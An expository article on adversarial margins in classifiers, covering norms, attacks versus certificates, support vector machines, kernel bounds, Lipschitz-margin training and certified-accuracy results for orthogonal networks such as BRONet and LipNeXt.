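# Adversarial margins in deep networks and in linear, nearest-neighbour and metric-learning classifiers

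## What is an adversarial margin?

The adversarial margin of an input is the length of the smallest change to it that alters a classifier's prediction. A classifier is a function that takes an input, usually a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and a change too faint to see turns the label into "dog", the photograph has a small adversarial margin, and the altered photograph is an adversarial example.

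Interest in adversarial margins dates from 2013. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and they posed the attack as a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Most of the theory since then concerns deep networks. It includes proofs that no small change can flip a prediction, training methods that push inputs away from the point where the label flips, and arguments that large margins on training data mean good performance on new data. But linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers have adversarial margins too, and it is not obvious how much of that theory applies to them.

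### Measuring a change

An attacker changes an input by adding a vector δ to it. The l1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For δ = (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. The norm used to measure the attacker's change is called the threat norm, and a radius means little unless the threat norm is stated. For example, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, adding 0.1 to every pixel changes an image by 0.1 in the l-infinity norm and 2.8 in the l2 norm.

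For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, set up the minimisation problem whose value is the adversarial margin:

margin(x, y) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

If f misclassifies x, δ = 0 meets the condition and the margin is zero. For a correctly classified input, the margin is the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proves this from the fact that the nearest point outside a region lies on the region's edge. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) also accounts for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. This limits the attacker's options, so the margin either grows or stays the same.

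For example, suppose a classifier gives class A the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and class B the score 0, and predicts the class with the higher score. At x = (2, 1), class A scores 5. To flip the label, an attacker must change x enough to remove this 5-point lead.

- In l2 the cheapest way is to add (−0.6, −0.8), a change of length 1.
- In l-infinity it is to lower both coordinates by 5/7, or about 0.71.
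- In l1 it is to spend everything on the second coordinate, which counts for more, and lower it by 1.25.

The same input therefore has an adversarial margin of 1, 0.71 or 1.25, depending on the threat norm. (Each change strictly produces a tie, and the flip comes just beyond it. Nothing later depends on the difference.)

### Three quantities called "margin"

Researchers use the word "margin" for the distance above, which Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call the input margin in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They also use it for two quantities that a model's user can obtain with far less computation.

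The score margin is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. Papers on deep networks often call it the logit margin, logits being a network's raw output scores. In the example it is 5. Multiplying both scores by ten raises it to 50, but the same class still wins at every point, so the boundary does not move and the same change of length 1 still flips the label. The distance to a flat boundary is the difference in scores divided by the length of the difference in weights, which is 5/5 before the multiplication and 50/50 after it.

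Deep networks have no such simple divisor. Brau and colleagues give the example of a photograph on which a ResNet-56, a standard image network, has a score margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A score margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary only when combined with a bound on how fast the scores can change. Still, in most of the attack-resistant networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, inputs with larger score margins also tended to lie further from the boundary, with rank correlations as high as 0.86. This correlation helps identify the most fragile inputs, but it does not give their distances from the boundary.

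The other quantity is the distance gap, which is an input's distance to the nearest example of another class minus its distance to the nearest example of its own class. Suppose an input lies at 0 on a line, with an example of its own class at −1 and an example of another class at 4. The gap is 3, and a classifier that copies the nearest example's label changes its answer at 1.5, halfway between the two examples. If a feature map first multiplies every position by ten, the gap becomes 30, but the label still changes at an input of 1.5. A learned feature map can also distort distances unevenly. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the input into an arbitrarily large one in feature space, so a wide gap there does not show how far the input can move before its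 label changes.

### Attacks bound the margin from above, certificates from below

Solving the minimisation problem exactly is NP-complete for the common networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In practice, researchers can't compute the exact margin for networks of useful size, so they compute lower and upper bounds on it instead.

An attack is a search for a change that flips the label. If it finds one of length 0.3, the adversarial margin is at most 0.3. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, pulling the change back inside the allowed radius after each step. A failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger than that radius, since a better search might have succeeded. Khan and colleagues cite a re-test of 49 published defences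 with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Measured robustness was lower than the published figure for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight.

A certificate is a proved lower bound: no change shorter than the stated radius alters the prediction, whatever search the attacker uses. For a correctly classified input,

certificate ≤ adversarial margin ≤ length of any successful attack.

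Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change up to that radius, and robust error is one minus that share. Here too, certificates give a lower bound and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test inputs correctly, certificates cover 60 of those at radius 0.1, and an attack within that radius flips 20 of the other 35. Certified robust accuracy is 60%, and empirical robust accuracy, the share still correct after the attack, is 75%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the 15 inputs that neither method settles the certification gap.

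The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is sometimes close to zero. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network that withstood AutoAttack on 98.55% of MNIST test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, and they certified it as robust on 98.53%.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misclassifies an image, a certificate guarantees the same wrong label throughout a neighbourhood of that image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for everything, which certifies every input but is useless. They also note that an image that an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate for its wrong label. Robust accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both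 stable and correctly classified. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 10% at every radius.

### Robust without being certifiable, and the reverse

A model is robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change its prediction. It is certifiable if a computation can establish this. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other.

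The network that Melis and colleagues certified had learned partly from a "teacher" with the same architecture, which they had trained on attacked versions of the training images (adversarial training). At radius 0.1, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 98.97% of the test images, slightly more than its student. But a verifier, which tries to prove that no change within a radius flips the label, failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained network kept 73.26% accuracy under attack, but a verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

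Nobody can prove that the teachers in these examples are robust, because a proof would make them certifiable. The evidence for their robustness is that strong attacks failed, and such evidence has misled researchers before. Whether a network is certifiable also depends on the verification tool and the time limit, so a faster verifier could certify the same network.

Conversely, a margin can be easy to certify but tiny. An input's distance to a linear classifier's boundary has an exact formula, so anyone can certify it immediately. In the example above, the input (1, 0.51) gives class A a score of 0.04, so its l2 margin is 0.04/5 = 0.008. This certificate is exact, but a perturbation only slightly larger than 0.008 can change the prediction.

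### The classifiers

A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying each coordinate of the input by a weight and adding the results and a constant. It then picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is flat, which means a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The best-known linear classifier, the linear support vector machine, looks for the hyperplane with the largest distance to the nearest training inputs.

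A deep network passes the input through many layers, each typically a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. We can think of the network as a feature extractor, which turns the input into a new list of numbers, followed by a linear classifier. The decision boundary is flat in feature space, so the linear formula gives exact distances there, but the boundary can bend in complicated ways in input space, where the attacker makes changes.

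The 1-NN classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. The k-NN classifier takes a vote among the k nearest. In both, the output jumps from one label to another instead of changing smoothly, so there is no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard attack and verification methods for neural networks do not work on such models.

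A nearest-prototype classifier applies the 1-NN rule to a small set of learned points called prototypes. Ordinary 1-NN is the special case in which every training example is a prototype. Learning vector quantization is a classic way to place the prototypes. In its basic form, it takes one training example at a time and moves the nearest prototype toward it if their labels agree and away from it if they don't. For all these distance-based models, Voráček and Hein distinguish the distance the classifier uses from the threat norm, which measures the attacker's changes to the input. For example, a classifier may compare images by l2 distance while the attacker's budget is in l-infinity.

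Mahalanobis metric learning keeps the nearest-neighbour rule but learns the distance it uses, √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), where M is positive semidefinite, so the quantity under the root is never negative. Such an M can always be written as GᵀG, so the Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after the linear map G. If G triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the point (1, 0) moves from distance 1 to distance 3 from the origin, while (0, 2) stays at distance 2 and becomes the nearer point. Many methods learn M from triplets, each consisting of an input, an example of the same class that should end up close, and an example of another class that should end up far away. Wang and colleagues leave out the square root, which changes the gaps between distances but not which neighbour is nearest.

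### What it would mean for a result to carry over

Research on prototypes used margins in several ways before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. In *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues proved that half the distance gap never exceeds the distance to the boundary. They also showed that learning vector quantization roughly minimises a loss based on this half-gap, and they bounded the error on new inputs by the share of training inputs with a small half-gap, plus a term that depends on the number of prototypes and the amount of data.

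Whether deep-network results transfer to another classifier likewise depends on three questions. The first is whether the certificate holds, meaning that the quantity a user can compute is a lower bound on the adversarial margin. The second is whether optimising the training objective produces larger adversarial margins. The third is whether the generalisation argument is valid, so that margins on the training data are informative about inputs the classifier has never seen.

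Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A certificate can be valid but close to zero at every input because nothing in training enlarged it. Good margins on training data can also provide no evidence about new data, most clearly in 1-NN. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so unless duplicates have conflicting labels, 1-NN classifies the whole training set correctly under any Mahalanobis distance, even a badly chosen one, that keeps distinct examples apart. Wang and colleagues therefore remove each example from the stored set before computing its margin when they train a metric.

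## What can be guaranteed for a linear classifier?

With two classes, a linear classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of the score w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Adding δ to the input adds w·δ to the score, whatever the input is, so an attacker wants the shortest δ for which w·δ cancels the score.

How far a change of a given length can move the score depends on the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. This is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length at most 1. A change of length r moves the score by at most r‖w‖*, and the best-chosen change of that length moves it by exactly this much. For a correctly classified input, it follows that

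adversarial margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

The formula predates adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane, valid in any norm, to fit planes to data that no plane separates perfectly.

The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Take the classifier from the earlier example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, at a new input, x = (3, 1), which has a score of 8:

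| Threat norm | Dual norm of w | Adversarial margin | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 norm, 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) |
| l-infinity | l1 norm, 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (−8/7, −8/7) |
| l1 | l-infinity norm, 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, −2) |

With more than two classes, an attacker can aim for any class other than the predicted one. The distance to each is the predicted class's lead in score over it, divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the adversarial margin is the smallest of these distances. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives a lower bound on the margin for differentiable classifiers and shows that the bound is exact for linear ones. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the l2 case geometrically, with the smallest perturbation projecting the input onto the nearest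 hyperplane that bounds its class. This hyperplane need not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. If class A's score exceeds B's by 2 and C's by 3, but the weight differences have lengths 1 and 3, then the distance to B is 2 and the distance to C is only 1.

Limits on pixel values complicate the formula slightly. With w = (3, 4), b = −1 and x = (0.9, 0.1), the l2 formula gives 0.42, but the smallest change that reaches the boundary would make the second pixel negative. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the second pixel by only 0.1 and must lower the first pixel further to compensate, which raises the margin to about 0.58. The simple formula remains a valid certificate because the limits can only raise the margin. Hein and Andriushchenko give fast algorithms that compute the constrained margin exactly for linear classifiers in all three norms.

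### One boundary, very different margins

Suppose all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have the same weight a. The l2 norm of w is then 28a and its l1 norm is 784a. An input with an l2 margin of 1 has a score of 28a, so its l-infinity margin is 28a/784a = 1/28, or about nine grey levels out of 255. If only one pixel had a nonzero weight, the two margins would be equal. In d dimensions, the l-infinity margin lies between the l2 margin divided by √d and the l2 margin itself.

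Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial examples on the fact that many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score in high dimensions. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted with a smooth loss, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowered the correct class's score, the error rose to 99%. If pixels may leave their valid range, no l-infinity attack of that size does more damage to a linear model, so 99% is the exact robust error rather than a lower bound.

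*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that these changes are plainly visible, unlike the ones that fool deep networks on photographs. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 is an l2 change of length 7. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports nearly the same error rate with less distortion when the change follows the weights instead of their signs, which is the direction that reaches the decision boundary with the smallest l2 change. The objection seems right. It weakens the claim that linearity explains the fragility of deep networks, but it doesn't affect the margins of the linear model.

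### The support vector machine maximises the smallest margin

Suppose that some hyperplane separates the training data. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1, so that y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The support vector machine chooses w and b to maximise the smallest value of

y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂

over the training set, which is the smallest l2 adversarial margin of any training input. Yu (2021), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, derives the textbook version from this. Since rescaling w and b together does not move the hyperplane, one can make the smallest y(w·x + b) equal to 1. The smallest margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and maximising it means minimising ½‖w‖₂² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. Yu credits this version to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik in 1992, two decades before the work on adversarial examples.

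The same argument works for other threat norms, with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₂, but the resulting classifier can be different. Take one training input from each class, at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The l2 machine has weights proportional to (2, 1), and its boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the two points. Its l2 margin is √5 (about 2.24) and its l-infinity margin is 5/3 (about 1.67). A machine built for l-infinity minimises the l1 norm of w instead, which gives the second coordinate zero weight and a margin of 2 in both norms. Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) note that the Euclidean version is the most popular, so in practice "maximum margin" nearly always means maximum l2 margin.

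### Robust training and regularisation

When no hyperplane separates the data, the support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), summed over the training set, plus a penalty on the size of w. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the largest loss the attacker can cause. Deep networks need a search to approximate that maximum. In a linear model, the worst change of length ε simply lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖*, so

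worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)

In the example with a score of 8, an l2 attacker with ε = 1.5 lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 0.5.

The added term looks like the usual penalty on w, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that under certain conditions it is the same thing. Suppose that no hyperplane separates the training data, and that an attacker may change any of the training inputs as long as the lengths of all the changes add up to at most c. Then minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is equivalent to minimising

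c‖w‖* + the ordinary total hinge loss

The attacker can add at most c‖w‖* to the total loss, because each unit of budget raises it by at most ‖w‖*. Since the data are not separable, at least one example lies on the wrong side of the boundary or on it. Its hinge loss is already positive, so spending the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖*. On separable data there may be no such example, and the penalty may then overstate the damage.

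The shared budget is the most important condition, because an adversarial margin concerns an attacker who can change every input by the full radius. Suppose ‖w‖* = 2 and three training examples have y(w·x + b) equal to 3, 0.5 and −1, for a total hinge loss of 2.5. A shared budget of 0.5 raises the total to 3.5, in line with the theorem. A budget of 0.5 for each example raises it to 4.5. Penalising w three times as heavily would give 5.5, which is too high because the first example is far enough from the boundary that attacking it adds no loss. So a support vector machine with penalty coefficient c is not guaranteed to withstand changes of size c on each input. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point about logistic regression. Under adversarial training the extra term fades once the model is confident enough, while an ordinary l1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

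Xu and colleagues also used robustness to bound the error on new data. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. With enough data, almost every test example can be paired with a training example of its own class within distance c, and the penalised training loss bounds the error on such pairs. This proves that support vector machines approach the best possible error rate as data accumulate, for suitable kernels and a penalty that shrinks slowly. However, the argument is of little use at realistic sample sizes, because it divides the input space into cells of side c/√d and needs more examples than there are cells. For MNIST-sized images and c = 1, there are 28^784 cells.

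Because the worst case has a formula, adversarial training of a linear model is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses this convexity to build solvers for large problems. For least-squares regression under l2 attacks, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) finds that adversarial training behaves like ridge regression (which penalises ‖w‖₂²) with a penalty and learning rate that adapt during training. The choice of penalty still matters when the attack is already part of the loss. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when data are scarce, this choice matters more as attacks grow.

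Training can be slow even when the loss is convex. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses gradient descent on the logistic loss under l-infinity attacks of radius c, for a model without the constant b. If some hyperplane still separates the training inputs after every allowed change, w converges in direction, for any constant step size, to the unit vector that maximises the smallest value of y(w·x) − c‖w‖₁. When c = 0, this is the support vector machine's direction. For the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the limit is proportional to (2 − c, 1 − c) for c up to 1, so it moves gradually from the l2 machine's direction to the l-infinity machine's as c grows.

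The error in the direction shrinks only like ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which falls from 0.19 at a million steps to 0.15 at a billion. Feng and Paudice also prove that for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss remains a fixed amount above its minimum.

### Kernels turn the exact distance into a lower bound

A kernel machine is a linear classifier applied after a fixed non-linear map Φ, which sends each input to a feature space, often with infinitely many dimensions. The score of an input x is a weighted sum of the kernel values k(x, x′) between x and each training input x′, plus a constant. Each kernel value equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), so the score can be calculated without computing Φ.

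The linear formula gives the distance from Φ(x) to the boundary in feature space, m = |score| / ‖w‖. To turn this into a guarantee for the input, one needs a bound on how far Φ(x) can move when x moves by a distance r. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), expanding the square gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−γr²) ≤ 2γr²

since 1 − e^(−u) is never more than u. The map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2γ), and

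l2 adversarial margin ≥ m / √(2γ)

For every kernel, ‖w‖ bounds how fast the score changes with distance in feature space, as *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) proves. The rest of the argument depends on whether the feature map is Lipschitz, and *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) gives conditions under which it is. Xu and colleagues describe a kernel whose feature map is not Lipschitz. It equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, so any two different inputs are √2 apart in feature space, however similar they are. A feature-space margin smaller than √2 therefore guarantees nothing about the input.

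Even for the Gaussian kernel, the certificate can be far below the true margin. One example has inputs on a line, γ = 0.5, and the score k(x, 1) − k(x, −1), which changes sign at 0. Here √(2γ) = 1 and ‖w‖ ≈ 1.31.

| Input | Score | Certificate | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 4 |

The certificate shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary, because both kernel values approach zero. Bounding the slope only near the input gives a larger certificate than bounding it over the whole space. At x = 4, the steepest slope within 0.2 of the input is about 0.056, which is small enough to certify a radius of 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such local bounds for Gaussian kernels in any dimension, though they call the result "not very tight" because they bound each pair of training points separately.

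Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, likewise consider the feature-space approach of Xu and colleagues often too conservative, and measured robustness with attacks instead. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 40/255, while a small convolutional network kept 28.0%, even with adversarial training. But a support vector machine with the same type of kernel kept only 16.2%, so the kernel alone cannot explain the result. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, from attacks tuned for neural networks.

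Adversarial training also lacks an exact formula when the model is nonlinear. For small ε, Yadav and colleagues approximate the attacker's effect by penalising the dual norm of the score's gradient at each training input. In a linear model, that gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty reduces to ε‖w‖*. For general classifiers, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) describes the penalty as a kind of length of the decision boundary.

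The linear formula is exact because the boundary between two classes is a single hyperplane and the score has the same known slope at every point. In the kernel example, the slope at x = 4 is about 0.03, but a certificate for the whole space must allow for slopes up to 1.31. Brau and colleagues state more generally that, for two classes and l2 changes, a smooth score equals the distance to the boundary at points near it if the score's slope is exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary. A linear score divided by ‖w‖₂ meets this condition because its slope is 1 everywhere.

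## What does a deep network's score margin guarantee?

Dividing by the length of a weight vector turns a linear classifier's score margin into a distance. For a deep network, a Lipschitz constant takes the place of that length. Suppose that moving an input by an l2 distance r never moves the vector of scores by more than L·r, also measured in l2. Then for every correctly classified input,

l2 adversarial margin ≥ score margin / (√2 · L)

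Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let a be the change in the winning class's score when the input moves by r, and let b be the change in some other class's score. The vector of scores moves by at most L·r, so a² + b² ≤ L²r². The winning class's lead over the other class shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, which is at most √2·L·r, reached when |a| and |b| both equal L·r/√2. If the lead was larger than √2·L·r, the winning class still has the higher score.

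In the earlier linear example, class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, class B scores 0, and L is 5. At the input (2, 1), the certificate is 5/(5√2), or about 0.71, while the true margin is 1. The certificate is smaller because the √2 allows for both scores changing against the winner, but B's score is constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version for networks whose last layer is linear. It replaces √2·L with the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors. The example has no earlier layers, so the divisor is 1 × 5 and the certificate equals the true margin of 1.

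### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the label belongs to the highest of several scores, that the user knows L or an upper bound on it, and that L is defined with input changes measured in the threat norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the certificate for any lp norm, provided that changes in the inputs and in the scores are measured in the same norm. In the general formula of Brau and colleagues, the √2 becomes 2 for l-infinity, where both scores can change by the full L·r, and 1 for l1, where the two changes can add up to at most L·r.

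Differentiability is not a premise, which is convenient because a ReLU has a kink at zero. An earlier guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko did assume it, since their proof follows the winner's lead along the straight line from x to x + δ and bounds its gradient on the way. The advantage of their version is that it is local. For a chosen radius R and a rival class, it certifies the smaller of

R and (the winner's lead / the steepest slope of that lead within R of x)

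The certificate is the smallest such value over all rival classes, and the user can choose the R that makes it largest. A small R caps the certificate, while a large R may include regions where the scores change quickly.

A network with a single input x and two ReLUs shows how much these choices matter. Its score is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5, and it predicts class A when the score is positive. The score is 0.5 for every x above 0, falls to −0.5 as x goes from 0 to −1, and stays at −0.5 for lower x. It crosses zero at x = −0.5, so the input x = 1 has an adversarial margin of 1.5. Because there is one score for two classes, the certificate is the score divided by L.

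| Bound on the slope | Value | Certificate at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants | 2 | 0.25 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steepest slope within distance 1 | 0 | 1 |

(Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem excludes ReLUs, but Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, note that the Lipschitz argument works with local constants too.)

### Why an ordinary network gains little

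Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so in practice people bound it from above by multiplying the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. For a ReLU layer it is 1. The small network's first layer copies x into two units, so a change of 1 in x becomes (1, 1), which has length √2. Its last layer subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm √2, so the product is 2. But the last layer stretches a vector by √2 only if the two units change in opposite directions, which never happens in this network. Multiplying the constants treats every layer as if it stretched its input by the largest possible factor, and the resulting overestimate can compound with depth.

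Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the overestimate in an ordinary convolutional network. The computed constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certificate was 0.012, while attacks needed a median change of 0.97. Leino and colleagues found an upper bound of around ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, and 31.9% stayed correct under attack at an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), but the certificate covered none of them.

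Hein and Andriushchenko had expected this. Even with one hidden layer, their local certificates were up to eight times larger than global ones, and they concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. They were right about ordinary networks, but training can keep L small. In Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a target radius c, and the program adds √2·c·L to every score except the true class's before it computes the loss. A training example counts as correct only if its certificate reaches c. Training can achieve this by increasing the score margin or by reducing L. In the same architecture, this cut the overestimate of L from about 40 times to 1.42 times and raised the median certificate to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation an attack needed against the ordinary network.

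In principle, a global Lipschitz constant need not certify fewer inputs than local ones. Suppose a two-class network's local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε. Inputs with different labels must then lie more than 2ε apart. Leino and colleagues use this to construct a 1-NN classifier on those inputs, whose boundary is more than ε from each of them. Its score is the distance to the boundary, negative on one side. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies every input in the set at radius ε. This proves that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it or that it will classify new inputs well.

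Some ordinary networks would have small certified radii even with a better estimate of L, because their scores really do change that quickly. On one image, the ResNet-56 of Brau and colleagues has a score margin of 10.2 but loses it within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. The true L must therefore be at least 146/√2 ≈ 103, and no valid certificate for that image can exceed 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Its score margin must be about 0.24 × √2 = 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

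### Building a network with a known constant

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But the scaled matrix still shrinks vectors in most directions, so after many layers the differences between inputs may become very small. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

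Some early designs added a penalty for weight matrices that were not orthogonal, which makes the constant only roughly 1. Most later ones compute an orthogonal matrix from parameters that training can change freely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and V is any matrix with linearly independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 1), then W sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Two earlier designs, SOC and LOT, rely on a truncated series and an iterative square root. Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can break the guarantee that the constant is 1. Their own formula needs no such approximation.

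*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Each update multiplies the current matrix by another that is very nearly orthogonal, which the program approximates with a short series to save time. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces the weights with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues also proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions, and mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels.

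The non-linear steps also affect the guarantee. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases differences between negative values. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values, and LipNeXt replaces some values with their absolute values. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

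A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a large certified radius if the score margins are small too. GloRo (Leino and colleagues) builds the certificate into training by adding an extra class that means "not certified". GloRo raises each rival's score by the most that rival could gain on the winner within a target radius ε, and gives the extra class the highest result. Suppose the class scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At ε = 0.3, the winner could lose 0.3 and the runner-up could gain 0.3, so the extra class scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. This is below 2.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 2.2 and the network abstains. Since "not certified" is never the correct label for a training example, an ordinary classification loss penalises both errors and missing certificates.

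### Certified accuracy today

In 2021, GloRo certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255, with an accuracy of 77.0% on unaltered images. The table gives more recent results for LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) and BRONet (Lai and colleagues). ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Generated" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

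| Data | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 + generated | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 + generated | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
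| ImageNet + generated | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

Training with generated images helps a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, but it has two billion parameters, while BRONet has 86 million. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at larger radii. A separate LipNeXt, trained for an l2 radius of 1, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. This LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points below that of the LipNeXt trained for the smaller radius.

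These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an l2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one of them by 36 grey levels or all of them by about two-thirds of a level. A guarantee at this radius is therefore nearly useless against l-infinity attacks.

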